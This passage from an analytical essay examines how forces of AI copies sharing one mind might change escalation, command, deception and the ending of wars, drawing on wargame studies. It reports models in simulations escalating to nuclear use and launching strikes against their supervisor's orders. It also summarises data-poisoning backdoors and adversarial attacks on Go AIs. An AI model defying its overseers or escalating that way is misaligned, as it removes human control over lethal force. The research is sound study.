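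Enemies can also keep a conflict small by keeping to conspicuous limits, such as a border or a class of weapon, without explicit agreement. Schelling called these focal points. Goldstein cites Schelling's example of the Korean War, in which China and the United States fought each other in Korea but did not try to conquer each other's territory. Coastlines make good limits because an army can't cross one accidentally or gradually.

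Goldstein represents the choice between limited and total war as a game. These are the payoffs to one side, and the other side's are the same with the roles reversed:

| | The enemy limits itself | The enemy wages total war |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting oneself pays | 0.4 | 0 |
| Waging total war pays | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Let *q* be the probability that the enemy will limit itself. Restraint is then worth 0.4*q* on average, and total war is worth 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), or 0.1 + 0.2*q*. Restraint is therefore worth more only if *q* is above one half. At 0.6, restraint is worth 0.24 and total war 0.22, but at 0.4 the figures are 0.16 and 0.18. A modest loss of confidence in the other side's restraint can therefore move both sides from a limited war, worth 0.4 to each, to a total war, worth 0.1 to each.

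A shared-mind force could raise or lower that confidence. If its units reliably stopped at a river, the enemy would soon learn to expect it. Human units are less consistent, so a government whose patrol strays across the river can plausibly blame a lost lieutenant. But if one copy in a shared-mind force crossed, the enemy might conclude that every other copy was about to do the same. In this game, that belief alone could make total war the better choice.

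In the war Goldstein describes between AI systems and people, the AI side might have no civilians, cities or territory for its enemy to spare in return. Two human governments with shared-mind forces would still have all three, so they could still treat crossing a border, attacking a city or using a nuclear weapon as a limit. The customs most at risk are those that protect soldiers who can no longer fight.

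Schelling thought that a limit is stronger if each side can respond to a breach in kind. In October 1942, after Allied raiders had tied the hands of German prisoners, Germany chained more than a thousand Allied prisoners. Britain and Canada chained German prisoners in return, and both sides had abandoned the practice by the end of 1943. A state that sent only machines would have no prisoners in enemy hands, so if it mistreated enemy prisoners, the enemy could not respond in kind.

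| Customary limit | Only one side sends soldiers | Both sides send only machines |
|---|---|---|
| Staying behind a border | Both can observe it | Both can observe it |
| Not using nuclear weapons | Both can observe it, if both have them | Both can observe it, if both have them |
| Sparing cities | Both can observe it | Both can observe it |
| Treating prisoners well | Only one side has captured soldiers to protect | Rarely needed |
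| Truces to collect the wounded and dead | Only one side needs them | Rarely needed |
| Destroying machines but killing nobody | Only the side with soldiers can fight this way | Both can observe it |

In a war between two machine armies, the first human death might serve as a limit on escalation, which it can't do in a war between human armies. Both governments would know at once when someone had died, and they could easily explain the limit to the public. If only one side has human soldiers, its opponent can't attack its army without killing people, so the limit offers neither side much.

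Even the better limits would be harder to keep when the targets are the data centres that run a shared mind, because, as Goldstein points out, these may be inside cities, where an attack would kill many civilians. A government could move its data centres away from people, which would make the limit around cities clearer but would also make the centres easier to attack. Goldstein revives a suggestion that the physicist Leo Szilard made in 1955, in which a state publishes a "price list" of what it would destroy in return for each kind of attack. The list might match a city with a computing centre. For this to work, both governments would have to believe the list, and the people who live in a city would not see its loss as remotely comparable to the loss of a data centre.

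### After the loss of a machine

The best evidence that machines could make crises calmer is that governments seem to respond less forcefully to losing them than to losing crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

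In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this difference on 28 people with military experience. He divided them into seven teams, which each had 30 minutes to plan a response to an incident. An imaginary country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three read that it was a plane whose crew of four had died. The scenario was otherwise the same.

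All three teams that had lost a crew proposed military strikes, but none of the four that had lost a drone did. One of those four moved later flights further from the border, and another planned to send fighter escorts and threatened force if it lost another drone. If the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams choosing strikes were exactly the three that had lost a crew. Lin-Greenberg also found support for this difference in a survey experiment on military officers.

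He expected retaliation to come from both anger and a practical wish to prevent further attacks. Two of the three teams that had lost a crew talked about punishing Katunia, and none of the others did. The price of the aircraft seems to matter less. In 2019 Iran shot down an American naval drone worth $130 million. President Trump stressed that there was "nobody in the drone", and the United States responded with a cyberattack. But deaths don't always lead to strikes. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, President Nixon sent a fleet but did not attack.

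These results apply to a shared-mind force as long as people decide how to respond to its losses and those losses are small. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks on drones could bring stronger retaliation, especially from a state that has few drones. A government that feared losing its controller or main data centre would have a strong reason to strike first.

Machines may also lead to more incidents, since governments risk less by sending them. In a talk reported in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg expected conflicts to become more frequent but generally less intense. If a government is a fifth as likely to retaliate for a lost machine as for a lost crew, but loses five times as many machines as it would have lost crews, it will retaliate just as often.

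### Holding fire everywhere at once

On the same day that Arkhipov helped to calm the captain of B-59, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow and killed its pilot. President Kennedy considered bombing the air-defence sites. The officers in Cuba brought nuclear war closer by acting on their own judgement, although Arkhipov may have helped to prevent it by using his.

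In a tense stand-off, any one unit can start the shooting. Suppose 100 units watch a border, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly opening fire during the crisis. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one fires is 63 per cent. If one mind with the same chance of error decides for all of them, it is 1 per cent. Separate minds therefore make a crisis more dangerous when one frightened person can begin an attack, though they make it safer when several people must consent to one.

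The hundredth case would be much worse for the force with one mind, because all 100 units would fire together. An enemy that can overlook one shot from a nervous sentry could hardly overlook an attack along the whole border. In practice, though, a copy facing a real threat might fire while the others held back, and the government could then order them to keep holding back. Human commanders can give the same order, as Moscow could have in 1962, but they can't be sure everyone will obey.

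A government might combine the two advantages by giving the machines a strict rule to hold fire and requiring several people to approve any exception. It would then probably lose more machines in a surprise attack.

### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments so far have mostly put language models in charge of countries, not individual weapons. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated 14 days of diplomacy and conflict among eight imaginary nations, each run by a language model. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. All five models tested, which were early ones such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated somewhat, sometimes suddenly. The nations tended to arm against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

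In each simulation, one model ran all eight nations. Copies of one mind can therefore prepare for war against each other if each is told to defend a different country. The experiment doesn't show whether the copies escalated because they were alike, since no simulation mixed different models.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones in these simulations. It also describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar dangers in 12 newer models. In some of that study's simulations, models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, so a force's ability to disobey could start a war as well as stop a massacre.

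Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of whether copies would lack a dissenting officer, reported in *Human vs. Machine*. They gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a war game about a crisis between American warships and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon, then responded after it misfired and killed militia members. In separate simulations, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, each writing the discussion of a whole team of six before stating its decisions.

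The human and simulated teams chose about half of the 21 possible actions at similar rates. But the simulated players made short statements, seldom disagreed and rarely responded to each other except to agree. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony", and it persisted even when they stressed that the players had to reach agreement through discussion. Describing all the players as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no statistically significant difference to the decisions.

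This harmony did not consistently make the models more aggressive. In the first part of the game, they chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did. But among players that began with de-escalatory actions, the chance of aggressive actions in the second part was 73 per cent for GPT-4 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o, compared with 65 per cent for the experts. Longer simulated discussions also made the teams more aggressive and less likely to choose passive options.

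A staff of real copies might argue more than the six characters in this experiment, because copies on different ships would have different evidence, while one model wrote all six characters' lines. The discussions were already better with GPT-4 and GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5. Still, the experiment suggests that telling copies to play different officers may change what they say without giving a commander a real second opinion.

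In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

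In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme move, but the simulation raised it to all-out war. The simulation sometimes replaced a move with a more extreme one to imitate accidents, and only the side whose move was replaced knew it was an accident.

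All the models treated the first use of nuclear weapons, the main focal point in nuclear strategy, as a special step, but this did not stop them from crossing it. The limit they kept to most was the one between battlefield use and all-out war. The options included eight ways to give ground, from a minor concession to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. When one side took a nuclear step, which could be no more than a threat, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

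Each model also played one game against a copy of itself. Two copies of Claude had reached the nuclear steps by turn 4, and their game ended by turn 7. Two copies of Gemini reached them on the first turn and finished on turn 9. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear threats. Pairing a model with a copy of itself therefore guarantees neither peace nor war. Each pair played only one game, and the scenarios differed, so the differences in outcome may not come from the models alone.

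GPT-5.2 was also cautious only in games without a deadline, and it lost all of those against the other models. When there was a deadline, it escalated much further and won three-quarters of its games. Payne notes that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, which makes the effect of the deadlines hard to isolate. A ministry that had tested its force's shared mind only in crises without deadlines might find that all the units became more aggressive at once when an ultimatum was about to expire.

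How often models choose nuclear weapons in a game is a poor guide to how often they would do so in reality. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) compares how nine models play a nuclear game in different languages. It reports that several of them refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but that all nine played when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Payne's models also played roles, including that of an unpredictable leader, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Those models may have been writing the kind of story that usually follows such a briefing.

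The games are better at showing designers which weaknesses to look for, such as sudden changes under a deadline, an unwillingness to concede and advisers who all agree. An article in War on the Rocks argues for calibrating AI players and running wargames many times as controlled experiments. None of the experiments described here compared a force of copies with a force of different minds in the same crisis, with the same weapons and information. Lin-Greenberg's method of changing one detail and keeping the rest of the scenario fixed would suit this question. Researchers could put one model in charge of every border post in some games and a different model in charge of each post in others, then compare how often a false alarm led to war.

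## Command, deception and ending a war

A government can keep a crisis under control only if its orders reach the units in time and the units understand them. Human armies have never been able to count on either, and have built their command systems around that weakness. A shared-mind force would have other weaknesses, which its enemies would look for. It would also lack some of the ways human armies stop fighting.

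### Why armies let subordinates decide

After Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena in 1806, Prussian reformers concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Over the following decades they developed *Auftragstaktik*, which the American army calls mission command. A commander gives subordinates a goal, resources and a deadline, and they choose the means. They may depart from earlier instructions if the situation has changed. The U.S. Army's manual on mission command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), quotes an American rule from 1905 that when orders travel slowly, they should stress the goal and "leave open the means to be employed".

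The manual also cites the "thunder runs" of 2003, in which American armour drove into Baghdad. David Perkins, who commanded a brigade there, credited senior commanders who had made their intent clear and trusted their subordinates' judgement. His view may be biased, since he was one of those subordinates.

Human armies find it hard to build the trust that mission command requires. According to The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019), trust alone explains why mission command works very well in some units and badly in others. War Room (2025), the Army War College's online journal, attributes leaders' difficulty applying it at their home bases to bureaucratic caution and a lack of trust. Technology also tempts generals to take decisions back from their subordinates. Brookings' *Tactical Generals* describes commanders who can watch the lowest-level troops in real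 time and send them orders directly.

A general commanding copies of one mind would have less need to worry about which captains were reliable. He could also test the wording of an order on a private copy before sending it. But if he missed an ambiguity, every unit might misread the order in the same way. A hundred human captains told to "secure the town" would interpret the order differently, and some would probably do what he meant.

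A single controller might not need mission command. The Lightning Press' *Mission Command* reproduces the army's case for delegating, which is partly that no one person knows enough to make every important decision, or could keep up with the number of them. A machine that took in every sensor report might know enough and keep up, as long as the reports kept arriving.

### When the radio fails

In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, so some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable instead. Matthew Corbett, an American intelligence officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in 2025, suggests loading a simple version of the commander's intent into each drone before launch. In his imagined mission, jamming cuts off a group of reconnaissance drones. Each flies to a list of places, looks for a list of targets and works out their coordinates. It then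 heads back towards its operator until the link returns and it can report them. Corbett thinks the necessary techniques exist, but no single military system yet combines them.

An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues more broadly for putting the commander's intent into the software early, because a machine that has to stop and ask for approval loses time and the human gets only a few options to choose from.

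Corbett's drones would follow a list, but copies of a more capable mind might coordinate in situations that nobody had listed, because each could work out what the others would do. Thomas Schelling once asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York without having arranged a time or place. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Copies should find this easier than strangers do, though small inconsistencies add up. If each copy independently goes to the usual meeting place nine times in ten, two copies will both be there 81 per cent of the time, but ten will all be there only 35 per cent of the time. Engineers could fix this by making the software give the same answer whenever it has the same information.

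Copies with different information have a harder problem. Suppose two columns each watch a road, and an enemy force is equally likely to be on the east road, on the west road or still at its base. Beating it takes both columns. A column that sees the enemy stays where it is, but one that sees an empty road must choose between the other road and the enemy's base.

| How the columns decide | Chance that both reach the enemy |
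|---|---|
| They share what they see by radio | 100% |
| No radio, and each guesses separately | 42% |
| No radio, and both go to the other road if their own is empty | 67% |
| The same rule, but the enemy knows it and stays at base | 0% |

Copies could each calculate that going to the other road gives the best odds, and each could rely on the other to reach the same answer. Two human officers would do just as well if they had agreed on the rule beforehand. Modern War Institute's *The Commander's Path to Victory* similarly recommends that human units in a communications blackout coordinate through a shared understanding of the mission. The copies therefore have an advantage only in situations that nobody planned for, and they lose it if the enemy can predict them too.

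Units run by one controller can't do any of this once jamming cuts their links. Moving the controller closer to the fighting would shorten the links but expose it to attack. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* considers a similar choice for autonomous aircraft, which could take orders from a pilot flying nearby or from a distant command post. Russia's experience suggests that a single system for a whole army is hard to build in wartime. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, the fighting in Ukraine exposed the limits of centralised modernisation, and developers turned to software that helps local forces manage drones and connect them with artillery.

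### Lindsay's objection to automated command

The political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts that any army could automate command smoothly. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, he argues that AI makes predictions, which are useful only to someone with good data and a clear idea of what matters. You can't decide whether to carry an umbrella from a weather forecast alone, because the decision depends on how much you mind getting wet. Businesses can provide both the data and the judgement because they work within stable institutions, such as common standards and enforceable contracts. In war, enemies falsify the data, each campaign differs from the last, and governments argue about what they are fighting for.

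The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out eight conditions for successful machine learning, and Lindsay finds nearly all of them hard to meet in war. One is that the task should not change quickly, so AI that speeds up a war makes its own work less reliable.

His main historical case is President Reagan's plan for an automated defence against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the project because he thought nobody could write trustworthy software for it. The designers couldn't know what the enemy's decoys would look like or test the system realistically before a war. Armies normally repair faulty software in the field. Parnas described programmers flying out to ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks in Vietnam. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for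 such repairs.

Lindsay expects automation to work best in logistics and administration, where war most resembles peacetime business. He thinks automation will make armies more dependent on people, who must maintain the systems and keep deciding what they are for. He also thinks fully autonomous robot armies may be impossible.

The objection is strong against a single controller, which needs reliable data from the whole battlefield, but weaker against copies that can make judgements for themselves. Lindsay, writing when ChatGPT was new, called judgement a purely human task. Language models have since chosen between war and concession in simulated crises without anyone ranking the outcomes for them, though they often chose badly. A capable copy might also repair its own software in the field, although it would then differ from the other copies.

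A shared mind would not settle the political arguments that Lindsay describes. If half the cabinet wants to recover a province and the other half wants to overthrow the enemy's government, the units won't know when they have won, even if they agree perfectly with one another.

He also predicts that enemies will respond to automation by attacking the data and judgement it needs. They could feed an army false data or create situations its systems weren't trained for. An army with one mind would give them a single target to study.

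### Tricks that work everywhere

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes an American test in which engineers spent six days training a camera system to detect approaching marines. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system detected none of them, because it had learned to recognise people walking. A human sentry would have noticed a moving box. If every sentry on a border ran the same software, the same trick would work at every post.

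Much stronger systems can have gaps like this. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games with a strategy that would not fool a decent amateur. People could learn the strategy, and it also worked against other leading Go programs.

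A shared-mind force might correct a weakness everywhere as soon as it found one, but the correction may leave similar weaknesses in place. KataGo's developers trained it against the attack, yet in a follow-up study none of three defences withstood newly trained attackers.

Rapid correction also gives the enemy a reason to save a good trick. Suppose a decoy fools every unit that meets it, and the force needs three days to notice and correct the error. An enemy who uses the decoy on 20 units a day will fool 60 before then. If he saves it for the morning of his main attack, he may fool all 1,000 units.

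A whole human army can also be misled at once if the enemy deceives its commanders. In 1944 the Allies used double agents and dummy equipment to convince the German high command that the main invasion would come near Calais. Strong German forces stayed there for weeks after the Normandy landings, regardless of any doubts individual soldiers may have had. A shared mind would extend this risk to decisions that human armies leave to sergeants.

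### Captured copies and a corrupted source

An enemy looking for a trick worth saving would want a copy of the shared mind to practise on. The closest precedent may be the Enigma machine, which enciphered German military messages. In May 1941 the British captured the submarine U-110 with its codebooks, which helped them read messages to other submarines. In February 1942 the German navy gave its submarines a new version of the machine, and British codebreakers could not read their traffic for about ten months. The Germans made this change without knowing that the British had captured the codebooks. They investigated more than once and concluded each time that their cipher was safe.

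Similarly, a shared-mind force could replace its model after a capture, if it knew about the capture and had another model ready. It could design units to erase themselves, though a damaged unit might fail to. The ministry could also assume that the enemy already had a copy. It would have thousands of copies of its own, so it could attack them in every way it could think of and correct the weaknesses it found. It would still be at a disadvantage, because the enemy would need to find only one serious weakness that the ministry had missed.

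Human armies are vulnerable to mutiny. In 1917 Germany helped Lenin return to Russia, hoping he would take the country out of the war, but he still had to win over large numbers of soldiers and workers. An enemy can't turn copies of one mind against their government one regiment at a time, so it would try to corrupt the source they are all copied from.

Sabotaging a shared mind through its training data may take less effort than it sounds. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues added harmful documents to the text from which language models learn. About 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a chosen phrase, and larger models did not need more. A force whose shared mind failed this way during an attack would be in serious trouble. However, the models tested were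 small by current standards, and producing gibberish is much simpler than changing sides.

The defences are mostly forms of redundancy. Gradual updates and a mixture of models would help here too. A ministry could keep an older version that it trusted and have separate teams build and check each new one. In *The First (and Only) Law of Robotic Warfare*, published in The Strategy Bridge, Sorin Matei proposes giving each machine several independent routines that each have slightly different information and decide together. These measures would make corruption harder, but they would also make the units less alike and so worse at predicting one another when the radio failed.

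### Fear as a brake

Human soldiers can help end a war by refusing to keep fighting. In the last four months of the First World War, the Allies took about 385,000 German prisoners. In late October 1918, German sailors refused to put to sea for a final battle with the British fleet, and their mutiny grew into a revolution that brought down the Kaiser two days before the armistice. Germany's generals had already decided the war was lost and asked for terms, so the mutiny hastened the end but was not its main cause.

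Fear acts as a brake on battle because at some point soldiers run away to save themselves, and the fighting ends whether or not their general wants it to. Soldiers seldom discuss this openly, since showing fear can make them a target. Officials who design a shared mind far from combat might therefore leave fear out without adding another brake.

Matei worries less about machines that rebel than about machines that are too obedient. He argues that precise, fearless machines in an even fight would keep destroying each other until almost nothing was left, because each side would accept any loss that caused the enemy an equal or greater one. He therefore proposes that all combatants make their machines fear their own annihilation and follow a version of the Golden Rule, treating other machines and people as they would want to be treated. He presents this as a thought experiment and expects the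 full technology to take decades.

Suppose two forces of 1,000 machines each fight and lose machines at the same rate. If fear makes both sides withdraw after losing 30 per cent, 1,400 machines survive. If only one side's machines are afraid, they withdraw when each side has 700 left, and the enemy takes the ground. Neither government would want to be the only one with frightened machines, and neither could easily check what the other had installed. Matei says the rule is in every combatant's interest, which is true if they all adopt it together.

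Fear could also make machines more dangerous to civilians. A frightened machine at a checkpoint would have a reason to shoot early, which would remove the advantage Arkin saw in robots that do not need to protect themselves.

A ministry could get some of the benefit by making the mind care about the survival of the whole force instead of each copy. It could also program the units to pause after a certain level of losses and ask the government whether to continue. But an enemy who learned that level would know how much damage to inflict. The government could also tell the units to continue every time, though it couldn't undo the rout of a human army.

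### What surrender would mean for a copy

A soldier surrenders to stay alive, and the Geneva Conventions make this a reasonable choice by protecting prisoners. These protections apply to persons, so under present law a captured machine is enemy equipment, and its captor may keep, dismantle or use it. A copy that didn't mind being destroyed would gain little by surrendering. Its government would lose a good deal if the enemy could study it, and would probably order its copies never to surrender.

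If states did decide to treat copies as prisoners, perhaps because they came to think that the mind could suffer, they would need to rethink several of the present rules. Prisoners have to give only their name, rank, date of birth and serial number, but a captor could examine a copy's memory without asking it anything. Captors must send prisoners home once active hostilities are over, but they could return the machine and keep a duplicate of the mind. They could also turn one prisoner into a thousand. A useful rule would therefore have to ban copying and inspection, and violations would be very hard to detect.

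A disarmed human prisoner is fairly harmless, but a captured copy could keep sending information to its side for as long as it had power and a working radio. Its captor might reasonably insist on switching it off. Killing a human prisoner would be murder, but switching off a copy might be an acceptable form of custody if it could be restarted after the war.

Surrender by the whole force would be more useful than surrender by single copies. If one controller ran all the units, or all the copies accepted the same order, a government could end its side of the fighting with one message.

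### Ceasefires without splinter groups

Human armies don't always obey such a message. On the night of 14 August 1945, Japanese officers occupied the grounds of the imperial palace and searched for the emperor's recorded surrender announcement to stop its broadcast. They failed, and most of Japan's forces laid down their arms as ordered. Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda, hiding on a Philippine island, did not believe the war was over and kept fighting until 1974, when his former commander flew out to relieve him of duty.

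Copies that wanted whatever their government wanted would not seize a palace to prolong a war. But a jammed copy could keep fighting, as Onoda did, because it was still following the last order it had received. Designers could have each unit stop unless someone regularly renewed its orders, but then an enemy could stop the force just by jamming it. An enemy would gain even more by sending a false ceasefire order that every unit believed, so the units would need a reliable way to recognise a real one.

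Groups that reject a settlement are a common danger to peace. In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997), the political scientist Stephen Stedman called leaders and parties "spoilers" if they use violence to undermine a peace they think threatens their power or interests. Some have limited demands that negotiators can meet, some ask for more whenever they see a chance, and some will accept nothing less than total power. He argued that peacemakers should respond to each kind differently and that failure could be catastrophic, as it was in Angola in 1992 and Rwanda in 1994. Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major replied in 2007 that a leader's type matters less than whether the balance of power lets him do better by fighting.

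A shared-mind force should have very few units that break a ceasefire the rest accept. Suppose a human army has 200 local commanders, each with a 2 per cent chance of rejecting a ceasefire. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them accept it is less than 2 per cent. If one mind decides for all 200 units, the chance is 98 per cent, though in the remaining 2 per cent of cases no unit stops fighting. Even a small group that rejects a ceasefire can do great damage. The Real IRA, which had broken away from the IRA over its ceasefire, killed 29 people with a bomb in the Northern Irish town of Omagh in August 1998, four months after the peace agreement.

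But some of Stedman's spoilers were not splinter groups. Jonas Savimbi, who led the Angolan rebel movement UNITA, signed a peace agreement in 1991, lost the first round of an election the next year and returned to war. Perfect obedience would have helped him, because a leader with a shared-mind force could observe a ceasefire completely for as long as it suited him, then break it everywhere in the same minute.

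Tired soldiers can make it harder for leaders to return to war. Mozambique's peace agreement provided for a joint army of 30,000 from the two sides, but only about 12,000 soldiers volunteered. Most soldiers wanted to go home, which left either leader with fewer people to fight another war. Copies of one mind would not get tired of war in that way unless their designers had made them able to.

Disarmament would also be harder to verify. A human army that has disbanded takes months to reassemble, and its neighbours can see it happening. A government whose army shared one mind could delete every copy of that mind it had shown to inspectors, keep one hidden and use it to restore the rest in an afternoon. The copies would still need vehicles to control, so inspectors would do better to count those and the factories that build them.
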